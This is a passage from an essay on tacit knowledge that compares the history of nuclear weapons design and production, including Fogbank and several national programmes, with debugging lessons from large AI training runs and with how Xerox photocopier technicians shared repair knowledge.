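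Younger designers acquired judgement by working beside older ones. They received a lot of correction, most of it from colleagues and only a little from nuclear tests. They showed senior designers their simulation results and their interpretation of them, and were told what they had got wrong. Every design also went through long reviews before production. One designer told an anthropologist at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals, and that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule.

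One designer had tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook, but he gave up and told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the subject was "too dynamic". His failure is the most direct evidence in their study that the knowledge was hard to codify, but his explanation is ambiguous. He may have meant that the knowledge couldn't be put into words, or only that the subject changed faster than he could write. If it was only changing too fast, a group that kept revising the book might have done better.

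The factories needed judgement as well. Parts arrived with small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away or fully testing each one would have cost too much. The plants reported the defects to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each one mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. For one surface treatment, the factory relied on workers to judge by eye because no instrument it had tried was as good.

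The interviewees had a motive to stress their judgement. The United States was considering a ban on nuclear testing, which most designers opposed, and it helped their case if only people who had lived through tests could look after the weapons. Polanyi also had a motive, according to Dennis. He opposed state planning in science, and it suited him that scientists had knowledge no government could take over. But the minority in the laboratories who favoured a test ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered. The computing specialists might have gained from claiming that the codes were enough, but they didn't make that claim. Their testimony makes it unlikely that the designers simply invented the need for judgement.

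It is less certain that the interviews apply to simpler weapons. The designers had spent their careers getting the most out of small, light devices, and they described some of these designs as "near the cliff", meaning that a slight change in conditions could make them fail. Everyone agreed that such designs needed experienced judgement. People disagreed about how much that judgement mattered for larger and cruder weapons, where the physics is more forgiving.

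### Copying with and without the people

If documents were enough, a country with the drawings and the nuclear material should have been able to build a weapon without much trouble. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates for the five best-documented national programmes:

| Country | Work began | First test | Personal contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier weapon |
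|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Soviet programme had documents from the American project but not its staff. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb, and the Soviet team decided that copying it was safer than using its own design. The work still took four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, said that the information did little to reduce the experimental work, and that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists had most trouble with production, which they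 knew little about, and in 1948 the government sent an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of it.

More than twenty members of Britain's team had worked at Los Alamos, but they had left the written records behind, and in 1946 an American law ended the collaboration. They wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort. They could list the parts of the bomb clearly but didn't know how some were made, because nobody in the group had worked on them. In 1944 planners had expected all of atomic energy research to need a staff of under 400, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone. Worries about safety also led the team to change the design, so it had to give up making an exact copy.

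Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, although a simple theory of tacit knowledge would predict that its twenty veterans should have helped it finish sooner. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff, and that Britain had less money to spend on nuclear material. They may be right, but similar factors could then explain the other countries' durations too. All five countries had to produce their own material, which took far more people and money than design did, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how long it takes to design a weapon.

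It counts against them that, as far as they could establish, every country's first test worked, even where the designers had never met anyone with experience. The early failures happened inside the United States. Livermore opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up. Livermore had its first success in 1955. Dennis rightly uses these failures to show that well-trained people with the documents can still fail. But because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, its failures are better evidence about the risk of new designs than about the adequacy of old documents.

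Buying equipment can replace some skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. In its early days each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Iraq tried to overcome the difficulties of building a bomb in a similar way. From the mid-1970s it bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related computer programs, and its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was final and practical. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the programme's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

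Iraq also had bad luck when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and its task was harder because it was probably trying to fit the weapon on a missile. But the comparison with PCR explains part of the result. A PCR machine does all of the technician's old job, whereas Iraq bought general tools and still had to work out how to use them together.

In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, Livermore asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design one from public sources. They produced a credible design, which suggests that outsiders can get further on paper than the interviews about judgement imply. But they didn't have to build it, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with building. An AI system that writes a sensible plan for a training run has passed a similar test, but it might still be unable to keep the run going.

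These cases support Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes early failures more common, raises costs and delays success. They give less support to any stronger conclusion.

### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the same evidence that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Written knowledge that many libraries hold will survive anything short of a catastrophe, but tacit knowledge dies out if people stop practising it and train no successors. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, say two generations, the skill might be lost even though the drawings survived. People could then build the weapons again only by reinventing them.

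Older skills have been lost and rebuilt in a similar way. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools after industrial societies had lost the craft. They had no instructions, and nobody can be sure that they make them the way their ancestors did.

The paper gives three reasons not to take the idea too far. Later builders would know that nuclear weapons can be built, which would keep them going through early failures, much as trust in Checkhov kept the Glasgow group at work. They could also get some of the skill from neighbouring trades, such as civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives. And a cruder weapon might need much less skill than the elaborate programmes governments have run. Neighbouring trades probably help even more in AI training, because people run big computing clusters for many other purposes.

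Judgement can weaken in much less than two generations. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Interviewees recalled that designers relied more on their codes during the pause and trusted them more, especially as some of the older staff left. One said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the codes had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which put many of the weapons in doubt. The designers still had all their documents and most of their colleagues, but during the pause they had no tests to regularly show them their mistakes.

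The United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992 and has not resumed it. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, the laboratories now maintain the existing weapons through inspection, simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading and retired members in 1993 to discuss its future, several feared that designers with little data would certify weapons to please someone in Washington. One participant suggested that the country consider giving up the ability to design weapons altogether, and the record contains no objection.

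Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, divides their history into charismatic, routine and virtual periods, and asks how designers learned in each. In the virtual period, after nuclear testing ended, they have had to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and rewrite old two-dimensional codes in three dimensions for new computers. This work also takes skill, but it teaches different skills than testing did.

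"Uninvention" may be too strong a word for the effect of ending nuclear tests. Building a weapon takes knowledge from many specialties, and coordinating them is itself a skill. The British veterans, for example, each knew part of the work at Los Alamos, but even their combined knowledge had gaps. Specialists at the American laboratories still work together on the existing weapons, so much of what they know may have changed form rather than disappeared.

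It is hard to judge whether the knowledge in its new form is as good as the old. Designers used to check their judgement with nuclear tests, whose results didn't depend on which arguments they found convincing. Now the people who certify the weapons are also the best available judges of whether their own judgement has lasted, and nobody can check them fully without another nuclear test.

The laboratories don't assume that this knowledge will last unaided. The archive at Los Alamos holds tens of millions of original items, from engineering drawings to audio tapes, and staff there also record colleagues talking about the "art and craft" of their work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2020). One staff member said that a machinist with 40 years' experience knows how a part smells when it is right and how the sparks should look, and that "You can't download a brain." Los Alamos National Laboratory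 (2026) devoted an issue of its national security magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing knowledge. A newcomer can learn from a recording that the sparks matter, which deals with mismatched salience, but still has to stand at the machine to learn what good sparks look like.

### Fogbank

The laboratories had already seen knowledge lost when both the records and the people who held it were gone. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material that US factories made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. In 2000 the government decided to make it again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. By then the responsible agency had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, according to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

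Auditors at GAO, which investigates government spending for Congress, reviewed the refurbishment in 2009. Fox News quotes them as saying that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. This part of the loss was ordinary, and better files or a few interviews before retirement might have prevented it.

The Los Alamos article reports that the material still came out wrong after engineers had rebuilt the process. Modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that one of the ingredients used to contain. The impurity turned out to be essential, which the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had never known. Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge, and interviews with retired workers could not have recovered it. Routine chemical analyses of the old ingredients could have, if somebody had kept them, because records can include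 details whose importance nobody recognized at the time.

Poor management was also partly to blame for the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms reduction, objected to press reports that treated the delay as proof of vanishing expertise. It pointed out that GAO had criticised the agency for badly managing one of the programme's highest risks, at a cost of $69 million in overruns. The two explanations are compatible, because a well-run agency would have tried out the process early enough to discover what it had forgotten. The Center also reported that the agency announced in June 2009 that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, about eight years after the decision to restart production.

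### Weapons tests and training runs

Like a nuclear test, a company's largest training run is expensive and infrequent, so an engineer may see only a handful in several years. Teams prepare for it with smaller runs, as weapons designers did with codes and partial experiments, and their predictions are similarly imperfect. The storage bottleneck that Lablup's small tests missed is a modest example. An engineer who has watched several predictions fail will probably be better at deciding which small-scale results to believe.

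Both jobs also require many specialties. A training run needs people who understand networks, chips, storage, numerical methods and the model itself, and a fault can start in one area and appear in another. A company that hired twenty engineers from a rival could, like the British team, have a clear list of what the rival's system contained but no one who had worked on some of its parts.

The designers' remark about the cliff probably applies to AI training too. A team that trains a conventional model on a modest cluster, and accepts a low MFU, has room for mistakes. A team that tries a new design on more chips than anyone has used before has much less. Livermore's staff, who had all the documents, also chose the harder course. The need for judgement may therefore differ greatly between two companies that appear to do the same job.

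But training engineers get far more practice than weapons designers did. The jobs that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance were mostly much smaller than a frontier run, but they involved many of the same faults. An engineer can see hundreds of hangs and slow machines in a year and find out within hours whether a diagnosis was right, so nobody should need ten years to learn the common problems. A long apprenticeship is more plausible for problems that appear only at the largest scale.

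Training runs also leave better records than weapons tests did. Engineers can log the loss, the gradients and the state of every machine at every step without disturbing the run, whereas a weapons test destroyed the device and gave designers only a few totals. Engineers can also return to a checkpoint from before a failure, change one thing and see whether the failure happens again. Full logs offer some protection against losing knowledge as happened with Fogbank, because they preserve details that nobody has recognised as important.

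Code and settings can be copied exactly, unlike machined parts. If a team tidies up its software and the loss gets worse, it can restore the old version and compare the two line by line. Hardware is harder to reproduce. Weapons engineers found that replacement materials were never quite equivalent, that suppliers went out of business, and that improved parts failed in new ways. A training team faces similar problems when it moves its code to a new generation of chips or a different network. Settings that were right on the old cluster may be wrong on the new one for reasons that nobody wrote down.

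## What training engineers know that the documentation leaves out

Several teams have published accounts of large training runs that went wrong. The better accounts include the symptoms, the explanations the engineers tried first, and the eventual fix. Readers can often work out what the engineers needed to know and whether they could have learned it from a document. The best-documented cases date from 2021 to 2026, and practice has changed a good deal since 2021.

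### Training OPT-175B from GPT-3's settings

In late 2021 Meta set out to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper the year before. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they took most of their settings from that paper, partly to lower the risk of unstable training. Their run is therefore a rough test of how far a capable team can get by following documents. It used 992 chips for about two months, and the loss repeatedly diverged, meaning it climbed and didn't come back down.

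Zhang and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, which saves time and memory but rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, their software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before the backward pass and divided the gradients by the same factor afterwards. If the results became too large for the format, it lowered the factor. The team noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero while the outputs of the model's last layer (its activations) shot up.

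They used this to choose a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still at least 1.0 and the activations afterwards shrank instead of growing, then restarted from it with a lower learning rate. Other remedies worked less well. A simpler optimizer soon stopped making progress, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed only some divergences.

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation and don't claim to know why the loss diverged. Their rule for choosing a checkpoint can be stated in one sentence, so later teams could use it without having met them. Copying their published graph of the learning rate, with all its mid-run changes, would help much less, because the team made those changes in response to trouble in that particular run.

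The paper also doesn't explain some of the team's choices, such as why the model uses ReLU, a simple function applied inside each layer. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a reader's notes on the engineers' own records, reports that the team couldn't get an alternative called swish to work well with 16-bit arithmetic. Someone with only the paper might try swish and fail in the same way. But many later models, including Meta's own Llama series, use a variant of swish, so the obstacle probably lay in the team's set-up at the time, and the warning may no longer apply.

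Meta did publish the 114-page logbook. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company wanted to make it easier for other researchers to build on the work.

Part of the skill the OPT engineers acquired is now obsolete. Many teams use bf16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range, which largely removes the need for a scaling factor. Hardware failures also take up less of an engineer's day. On OPT they led to at least 35 manual restarts, in which engineers paused the run, tested the machines and removed the suspect ones. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, estimates that the job ran for only a little over half of the calendar time. For Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips, Foreman reports 419 failures in 54 days, with automatic recovery from 99% of them.

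### Four faults in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers a smaller run in much more detail. The company, which hosts and trains open models, used 384 chips for nearly a month to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. Its engineers had trained several models before and had tested their choices in runs of up to 100 billion tokens, but they still ran into four problems.

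Within hours of the launch, the number of tokens processed per second fell steeply. This hadn't happened in the tests, so the engineers listed what had changed. They were now using the full 24 terabytes of data and had set many more steps, and some machines might have deteriorated. Neither the extra data nor the extra steps seemed likely to slow the run, so they suspected the hardware. Their monitoring then showed that the drops coincided with slow disk reads. The storage system, which several teams shared, kept recently used files nearby and moved others to remote storage when it filled up. It was moving parts of the training data there during the run. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own disks and kept a spare machine with the data already loaded.

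The sharp drops continued, and the engineers still suspected hardware until they tested machines one at a time and saw the same drops on each. The only remaining explanation was the number of steps. When they cut it from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops became smaller. The cause was the dataloader, the code that feeds text to the chips, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. The engineers realised only then that they had never used this dataloader for a full-scale run, because they had trained the previous model, SmolLM2, with a different one. They copied the old dataloader into the new code and the drops stopped.

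The loss curve now looked noisier, which reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled the documents but not the passages within a batch. They checked and found that the dataloader was reading each document's passages in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a batch and cause a spike. Shuffling the passages took about an hour. Experience helped more here than with the other three problems. A newcomer would have had little reason to connect a noisy curve with shuffling, and might have accepted it because the model was learning.

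The fourth problem appeared two days into the next attempt, after about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling and benchmark scores were rising, but SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and poorer data. The engineers had tested nearly every other change between the two models, so they looked at tensor parallelism, which they hadn't tested. SmolLM3 needed it to run across two chips, whereas SmolLM2 fitted on one.

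A team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without splitting each layer across two chips, and the split version was consistently worse. The code had given both chips the same random seed, the number from which software generates random starting values, so the two halves of each layer started with correlated parameters instead of independent ones. The team found the bug within a day of noticing the gap and fixed it by adding each chip's number to the seed. They then restarted the run from the beginning, discarding about 18,000 chip-hours of work.

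Hugging Face credits this quick diagnosis to its earlier tests, which had left few possible causes. Much of what the engineers needed was therefore explicit knowledge of which changes they had tested and how SmolLM2 had scored at each stage. A newcomer could have looked this up in their files, but would still have had to think of comparing the two models.

### When experienced engineers guess wrong

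*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at ByteDance where experience didn't help. About 3,000 steps into a run on a thousand chips, an alert warned of a problem with the gradients. Expert engineers spent five days repeating the run, switching features on and off, and replacing kernels (the small programs that run on each chip), but made no progress.

The fault was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. It was in a kernel that handles the table of numbers representing each token, and it corrupted a few rows when rare combinations of tokens appeared. At the first training step with an incorrect loss, the error was about 0.00001 on a loss of more than 4.

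Zhou and colleagues found such faults by comparing a suspect run with a reference run. Their tool, OpGuard, records a short fingerprint of each operation's result in both runs and reports the first operation where the fingerprints differ. The engineers estimate that diagnosing the five-day bug this way takes 15 minutes, though they may be favoring their own tool. Other bugs on their list had taken between four hours and 14 days to find by hand. Even with OpGuard, engineers still have to use their own knowledge of the code to work out why the runs diverge.

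OpenAI staff described a similar search in a 2025 talk on training GPT-4.5. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, a summary of the talk, the team saw many seemingly unrelated errors and crashes and voted on the most likely cause. The explanation they had thought least likely was right. The bug was in the sum function of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building and training models. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* adds that the bug appeared rarely but kept recurring throughout the run, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that it led to wrong results without an error message.

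The vote was reasonable, because so many people use that function that an engineer who suspects her own code first will usually be right. But a very large run repeats each operation so often that it can trigger faults most users never see, which makes experience with smaller jobs a poor guide to the likely cause.

*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) calculates how often a bug could crash a different OpenAI system, which searches data for ChatGPT and isn't used for training. The program crashed if a certain signal arrived within a window of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds while it was handling an exception (an internal error report). That signal arrived about every 10⁻² seconds, so the chance of a crash was about 10⁻⁸ per exception. An overloaded machine could raise 10⁴ exceptions a second, so it would crash about once every 10⁴ seconds, or roughly every three hours. The engineers had at first thought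 the bug would trigger too rarely to explain what they were seeing. It had been in a widely used library for more than 18 years.

Those engineers had also been stuck because they mistook two bugs for one. A single faulty machine was causing some of the crashes. They had ruled out hardware because crashes occurred in several regions, and had ruled out exceptions because some crashes occurred in code that never used them. In each case, the evidence came from the other bug. They discovered the mistake by using a script that ChatGPT wrote to classify every crash from the previous year. The crashes fell into two groups with different patterns. More expertise about any one crash would probably not have helped, since they had already spent days examining one in detail.

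### Two failures at Argonne in 2026

Foreman's slides from August 2026 describe an 80-billion-parameter model whose loss became NaN within about a dozen steps in short tests to find a learning rate. The gradient norm became infinite one step earlier, while the loss still looked normal. Three optimizers failed, at steps 5, 9 and 14, and the one that had looked safest failed first. Because all three failed, Foreman blames the limits of bf16 in such a wide model rather than the tuning of any one optimizer. Although bf16 has largely spared engineers the scaling factor used for OPT, they still need to watch for numerical trouble.

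Engineers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, but this also made things worse, and the model failed at step 7 instead of step 29. Foreman recommends a long, gradual increase in the learning rate at the start and a cap on the size of the gradients. He reports a stable configuration, but his summary of production runs still lists the 80-billion-parameter run as failed at step 14, so it isn't yet clear that these changes will keep a full run stable.

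The other failure was a hang on the evening of 23 May 2026. A job completed 37 steps and then stopped writing to its log. After 30 minutes, monitoring software stopped the job, replaced the machine running its first process, and restarted the job. There was no evidence that this machine was faulty. The second attempt reached step 296 before the job's time ran out, but this doesn't show that the machine was at fault, since a restart alone might have fixed the problem.

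The software worked without a diagnosis because the engineers had learned from an earlier hang to check whether the log was still growing. In that hang, at step 803, the processes were still alive and the job kept sending its heartbeat signal. The communication library ignored its timeout setting, so the job sat idle until its allotted time ended. Someone reading the configuration file would have thought the timeout worked.

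### Which kind of knowledge was missing

Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge fit some of these incidents better than others.

| Incident | What was missing | Kind | What would have conveyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B: choice of ReLU | That the team had tried swish and failed | Concealed, for lack of room | The logbook |
| OPT-175B: diverging loss | How to choose a restart point | None: the team had to discover it | The team's rule, once it had found one |
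| SmolLM3: slow storage | That the storage system would move the data during the run | Mismatched salience | A warning from whoever ran the storage |
| SmolLM3: dataloader | That the old dataloader had helped SmolLM2 run steadily | Unrecognized | The old code, or a test with the full number of steps |
| SmolLM3: noisy loss | What poorly shuffled data does to the curve | Mismatched salience, partly ostensive | Two curves side by side, with a note on the cause |
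| SmolLM3: random seeds | That chips sharing a layer need different seeds | Mismatched salience | A line of code, or a comparison with an unsplit model |
| ByteDance: race condition | Where the error began | None: nobody knew | A comparison of each operation with a correct run |
| GPT-4.5: summing function | That a standard function was faulty | None: nobody knew | A report from an earlier user |
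| Argonne: hang at step 803 | That the library ignores the time limit | Mismatched salience | A sentence in the manual |
| Argonne: 80-billion-parameter model | Which settings are stable at that width | None: the team had to discover it | A record of failures on similar models |

Four of the incidents fit none of the kinds on Collins's list, which covers what experts know and fail to pass on. Nobody involved knew about these faults beforehand. Calling them tacit knowledge would invite Thornton's objection about the laser's lead. A newcomer is at less of a disadvantage here, because the experts had to search for the faults too. The experts' advantage was knowing how to search, and at ByteDance that wasn't enough until they had a better tool.

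Several of the other labels are doubtful. The label for seeds is right only if engineers elsewhere already knew the rule and would have mentioned it if asked. If nobody had thought about it, that incident fits none of Collins's kinds either. The same is true of the ignored time limit, which the library's developers may not have known about. The Hugging Face team may have known how its storage worked but not thought of it when planning the run. Collins designed his list for two groups who meet, and it is harder to apply when one team forgets or overlooks something it already knows.

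The old dataloader is the clearest example of unrecognized knowledge. Like the laser builders whose transformer happened to have the right inductance, the engineers relied on a component without realising how much it mattered until they replaced it.

None of the incidents requires knowledge that its owner can't explain. The engineers' reaction to the noisy loss curve comes closest. They could say afterwards what the curve reminded them of, but perhaps not how much noise would have been normal, or why this curve bothered them when others hadn't. Even so, a newcomer could probably learn much of this judgement from labelled examples.

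But these incidents are a selected sample, which probably leaves out the kinds of knowledge that are hardest to write down. Hugging Face complains that research papers report only what worked and make each decision look obvious in hindsight. Detailed records come mostly from organisations that want to share them. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public training logbooks, including those from Meta and BigScience, a project that Hugging Face started because it feared the knowledge would stay inside a few companies. Zhou and colleagues chose production bugs that their tool had helped to solve.

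A publishable incident also needs a cause that someone can state. If an engineer feels uneasy about a curve and lowers the learning rate, and nothing goes wrong, there is no incident to report. The table is therefore good evidence that many costly gaps can be filled with a sentence, a test or a line of code, but only weak evidence that engineers have no skill that is harder to write down.

### Runs that work, but worse than they should

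A training run with a subtle bug still produces a model that improves during training, unlike a TEA laser that won't lase. If Hugging Face had missed the bug in its seeds, nobody outside the company would have known that anything was wrong, even though Hugging Face expects that SmolLM3 would have ended up about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

A high loss, like a low sapphire reading, isn't proof of a mistake, because mediocre data or an unusual design can also raise the loss. Moscow's figure gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep looking, and SmolLM2's saved checkpoints let Hugging Face compare the two models at the same stage of training. Hugging Face advises teams without a model of their own to ask the makers of an open model for its checkpoints.

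Such a comparison helps only if the reference doesn't have the same bug. Hugging Face's own 3-billion-parameter tests had also used tensor parallelism, so they had the same bug, yet their results had seemed sensible. If the engineers had used those tests to predict the loss of the full run, the run would probably have matched the prediction. A company training the largest model anyone has attempted is particularly at risk, because much of its evidence about what to expect comes from its own smaller runs.

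Benchmarks can miss a fault as well. When Hugging Face later trained SmolLM3 to hold conversations, the scores looked acceptable, but the model ignored requests to play a character such as a pirate. A bug had deleted the character instructions from every training example. Fixing it didn't change the benchmark scores. The engineers had found the bug only by talking to the model, and they now recommend doing this even when the scores look fine.

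With the method that Zhou and colleagues use, engineers don't need to know what the loss should be. They need only compare two runs that should give identical results, and any difference they can't explain as harmless is a sign of a fault. This partly avoids the experimenters' regress, because nobody has to agree on the right outcome first. But if both runs contain the same mistake, their results will match and the comparison won't reveal it.

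Knowing what other teams have achieved is therefore valuable, even without knowing how they did it. Hugging Face planned for an MFU of about 30% when training a 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100 chips. By the rough formula, this takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and the chips have a combined peak of about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. Without interruptions, the run would take about 20 days at 30% and 30 days at 20%. A team that reached 20% and thought this was normal would have no reason to look for the cause of the extra ten days. If its engineers learned that a similar team had reached 30%, they would know that a search was worthwhile and roughly how much time to spend on it.

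An engineer who changes employers can pass on such a figure in one sentence, but it can mislead. Someone used to 40% MFU on a conventional model might spend weeks looking for a fault in a model like Beam, whose design makes a high MFU harder to reach. To use the figure well, an engineer also needs a sense of which training runs are comparable, which is harder to write down.

### What holds only on one cluster

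Some of this knowledge applies anywhere, and some only to a particular set of machines. Foreman expects other sites to benefit from his lessons about running an exact check after every software update, using benchmarks to judge whether a model is learning, and keeping spare machines to replace failed ones. He thinks each site will have to work out for itself how to set up the communication library, whether compiling the model speeds it up, and which optimizers stay stable.

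Even on one cluster, settings may not stay right for long. Argonne's team merged upstream updates into its code 46 times in seven weeks, and any of those updates could have changed the random numbers in a run.

Many of the local lessons come from equipment that several jobs share. Argonne's engineers tried saving checkpoints in the background so that training could continue. On a large job this overloaded the network that the chips also used to exchange results, and the job failed. They now limit how many processes save at once. A cluster with a separate network for storage might never have this problem. Hugging Face's storage trouble likewise depended on how full other teams had made the shared storage that month.

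Local differences can also look like faults. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Engineers at ByteDance spent three days on a mismatch that arose because the network's layout had changed the order of addition. Engineers can learn about this effect anywhere, but only someone who knew ByteDance's network could have guessed that rounding was the cause here.

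The most local knowledge is about individual machines. OpGuard detected 21 machines at ByteDance that produced wrong results during training even though they had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Bronson's team traced a faulty machine from the pattern of crashes but couldn't reproduce the fault in several weeks of stress tests. In both cases, engineers found the bad machines only by running real work on them.

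The way engineers search for such faults applies elsewhere. Hugging Face could rule out faulty hardware when its drops appeared on whichever single machine it used. At ByteDance, a fault from a run on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the smaller run left out the faulty machine. An engineer who has seen both results knows that reproducing a fault on fewer machines helps narrow down its cause, but that the fault may still be present if it doesn't reappear.

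If a new laboratory copied a frontier laboratory's files, the list of bad machines would be useless because the new laboratory's cluster would have different ones. The notes on network and storage would help only as far as the two sites were alike. An experienced engineer who joined the new laboratory would know what sort of faults to expect and how to look for them, but she would still have to learn that cluster by running jobs on it.

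## How the skill passes between engineers, and what happens when they stop practising

An experienced engineer who joins a new laboratory knows how to look for faults in a cluster she has never seen, partly because she has worked through faults with other people. The closest study of how people pass on this skill is probably one about photocopier repair.

### Repairing photocopiers with stories

Julian Orr joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, in 1979 to provide technical support for a new computer and colour laser printer. By 1984, according to the website Books in Progress, he was studying the company's repair technicians. His book about them, *Talking About Machines*, came out in 1996.

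Xerox's manuals led technicians from an error code through a series of tests to the part that needed replacing. The manuals worked for common faults, but Orr found that technicians solved the most baffling ones by talking. In one case, replacing the part indicated by the error codes changed nothing. The technician called in a specialist, and they kept running the machine and telling each other about similar failures until they had an explanation that fitted everything they had seen.

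Orr called these accounts war stories. Technicians used them to diagnose a machine, by building up a coherent account of what it had done and why. They also told the stories afterwards, over meals and at meetings, so that colleagues who hadn't been there could learn from the repair. The stories often included the customer. In *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, a review of the book, Geiger (2008) quotes Orr's view that the job was to maintain a "triangular relationship" between technicians, customers and machines. A training engineer has a similar relationship with the researchers whose code runs on the cluster, since their latest change may have broken it.

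Stories can convey more about diagnosis than procedures, because a procedure starts from a symptom its writer foresaw and gives the right action without the wrong guesses. A good story includes the order in which the signs appeared, what the engineer believed at each point, and what changed her mind. After SmolLM3's first drops in speed, for example, Hugging Face could have written a rule to check the disks whenever speed falls. That rule would have misled the team when the dataloader caused similar drops. Someone who has heard the whole story knows that the same symptom had two causes.

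Listeners can also interrupt with questions. When a colleague asks why she didn't suspect the network, an expert will often supply a detail she hadn't realised she needed to mention.

But a coherent story can be wrong. The OpenAI engineers who mistook two bugs for one were looking for a single explanation for all their crashes. Stories probably help most when a fault resembles one somebody remembers, and less when several faults overlap or the cause is new.

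### Eureka

Xerox later tried to store some of this knowledge in a database called Eureka. Technicians wrote short tips about faults and fixes, which others could search while on a job. Expert technicians vetted every tip, which helped others trust it, according to ServiceMax's *Xerox's Eureka* (2016).

The reported savings are large in total but modest for each repair. ServiceMax, which sells software to repair businesses, repeats Xerox's estimate that Eureka had saved more than $100 million in service costs. *Eureka!* (2000), a notice about an award that Xerox's European arm had won for the system, reports a 10% saving in parts and engineers' time. It adds that repairs were 5% shorter when technicians used Eureka for diagnosis, which is six minutes on a two-hour repair. The percentage saved in thinking time could be higher, because much of a repair is physical work that a database can't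 shorten.

These figures come from Xerox or from people with a reason to praise the system, and neither account explains how Xerox measured them. Technicians may also have used Eureka mainly for certain kinds of fault, which would make the comparison of repair times unreliable. Technicians also complained that many people had written tips about the same fault, which made it harder to find the right one.

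Cox's *Reproducing Knowledge* compares Orr's book with a later management case study of the same technicians. Orr describes their knowledge as elusive, spoken, improvised and social, while in the later study it has become something a company can put in a structured database, count and audit. Cox attributes the change largely to Xerox's need to rebrand itself and sell a product.

He is right that a tip conveys much less than a story. But if Xerox's figures are even roughly correct, technicians could write down a useful part of what they had been telling each other. With Eureka, the technicians also wrote and vetted the tips themselves, and they were more likely than a head office to know which details a colleague would need.

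### On call, on loan and on the move

No one seems to have done for AI laboratories the kind of close study that Orr did of photocopier technicians, so the following account of how AI engineers learn relies more on common practice than on close observation.

Within a company, much of the teaching happens on call, when engineers take turns responding to alarms from monitoring software, day or night. A newcomer usually shadows an experienced colleague for some shifts, then takes the lead while the colleague watches. By shadowing, the newcomer can learn the kinds of things the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov's visits, such as which reading to look at first or how long to wait before believing a result. The newcomer can also ask why the colleague ignored a particular alarm.

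On-call work also leaves more of a written record than a week in a physics laboratory did. Engineers discuss a failure in a chat channel, paste in commands and error messages, and leave notes for whoever has the next shift. A new colleague can read all of this years later. The record is weakest on things nobody thought worth typing, such as the graphs an engineer glanced at and dismissed.

Laboratories also hire from one another. A new colleague can bring habits and expectations she has never written down, including a sense of what a healthy training run looks like. How much she brings depends on how her old employer divided the work. An engineer who spent three years on checkpoints may know little about her former employer's network.

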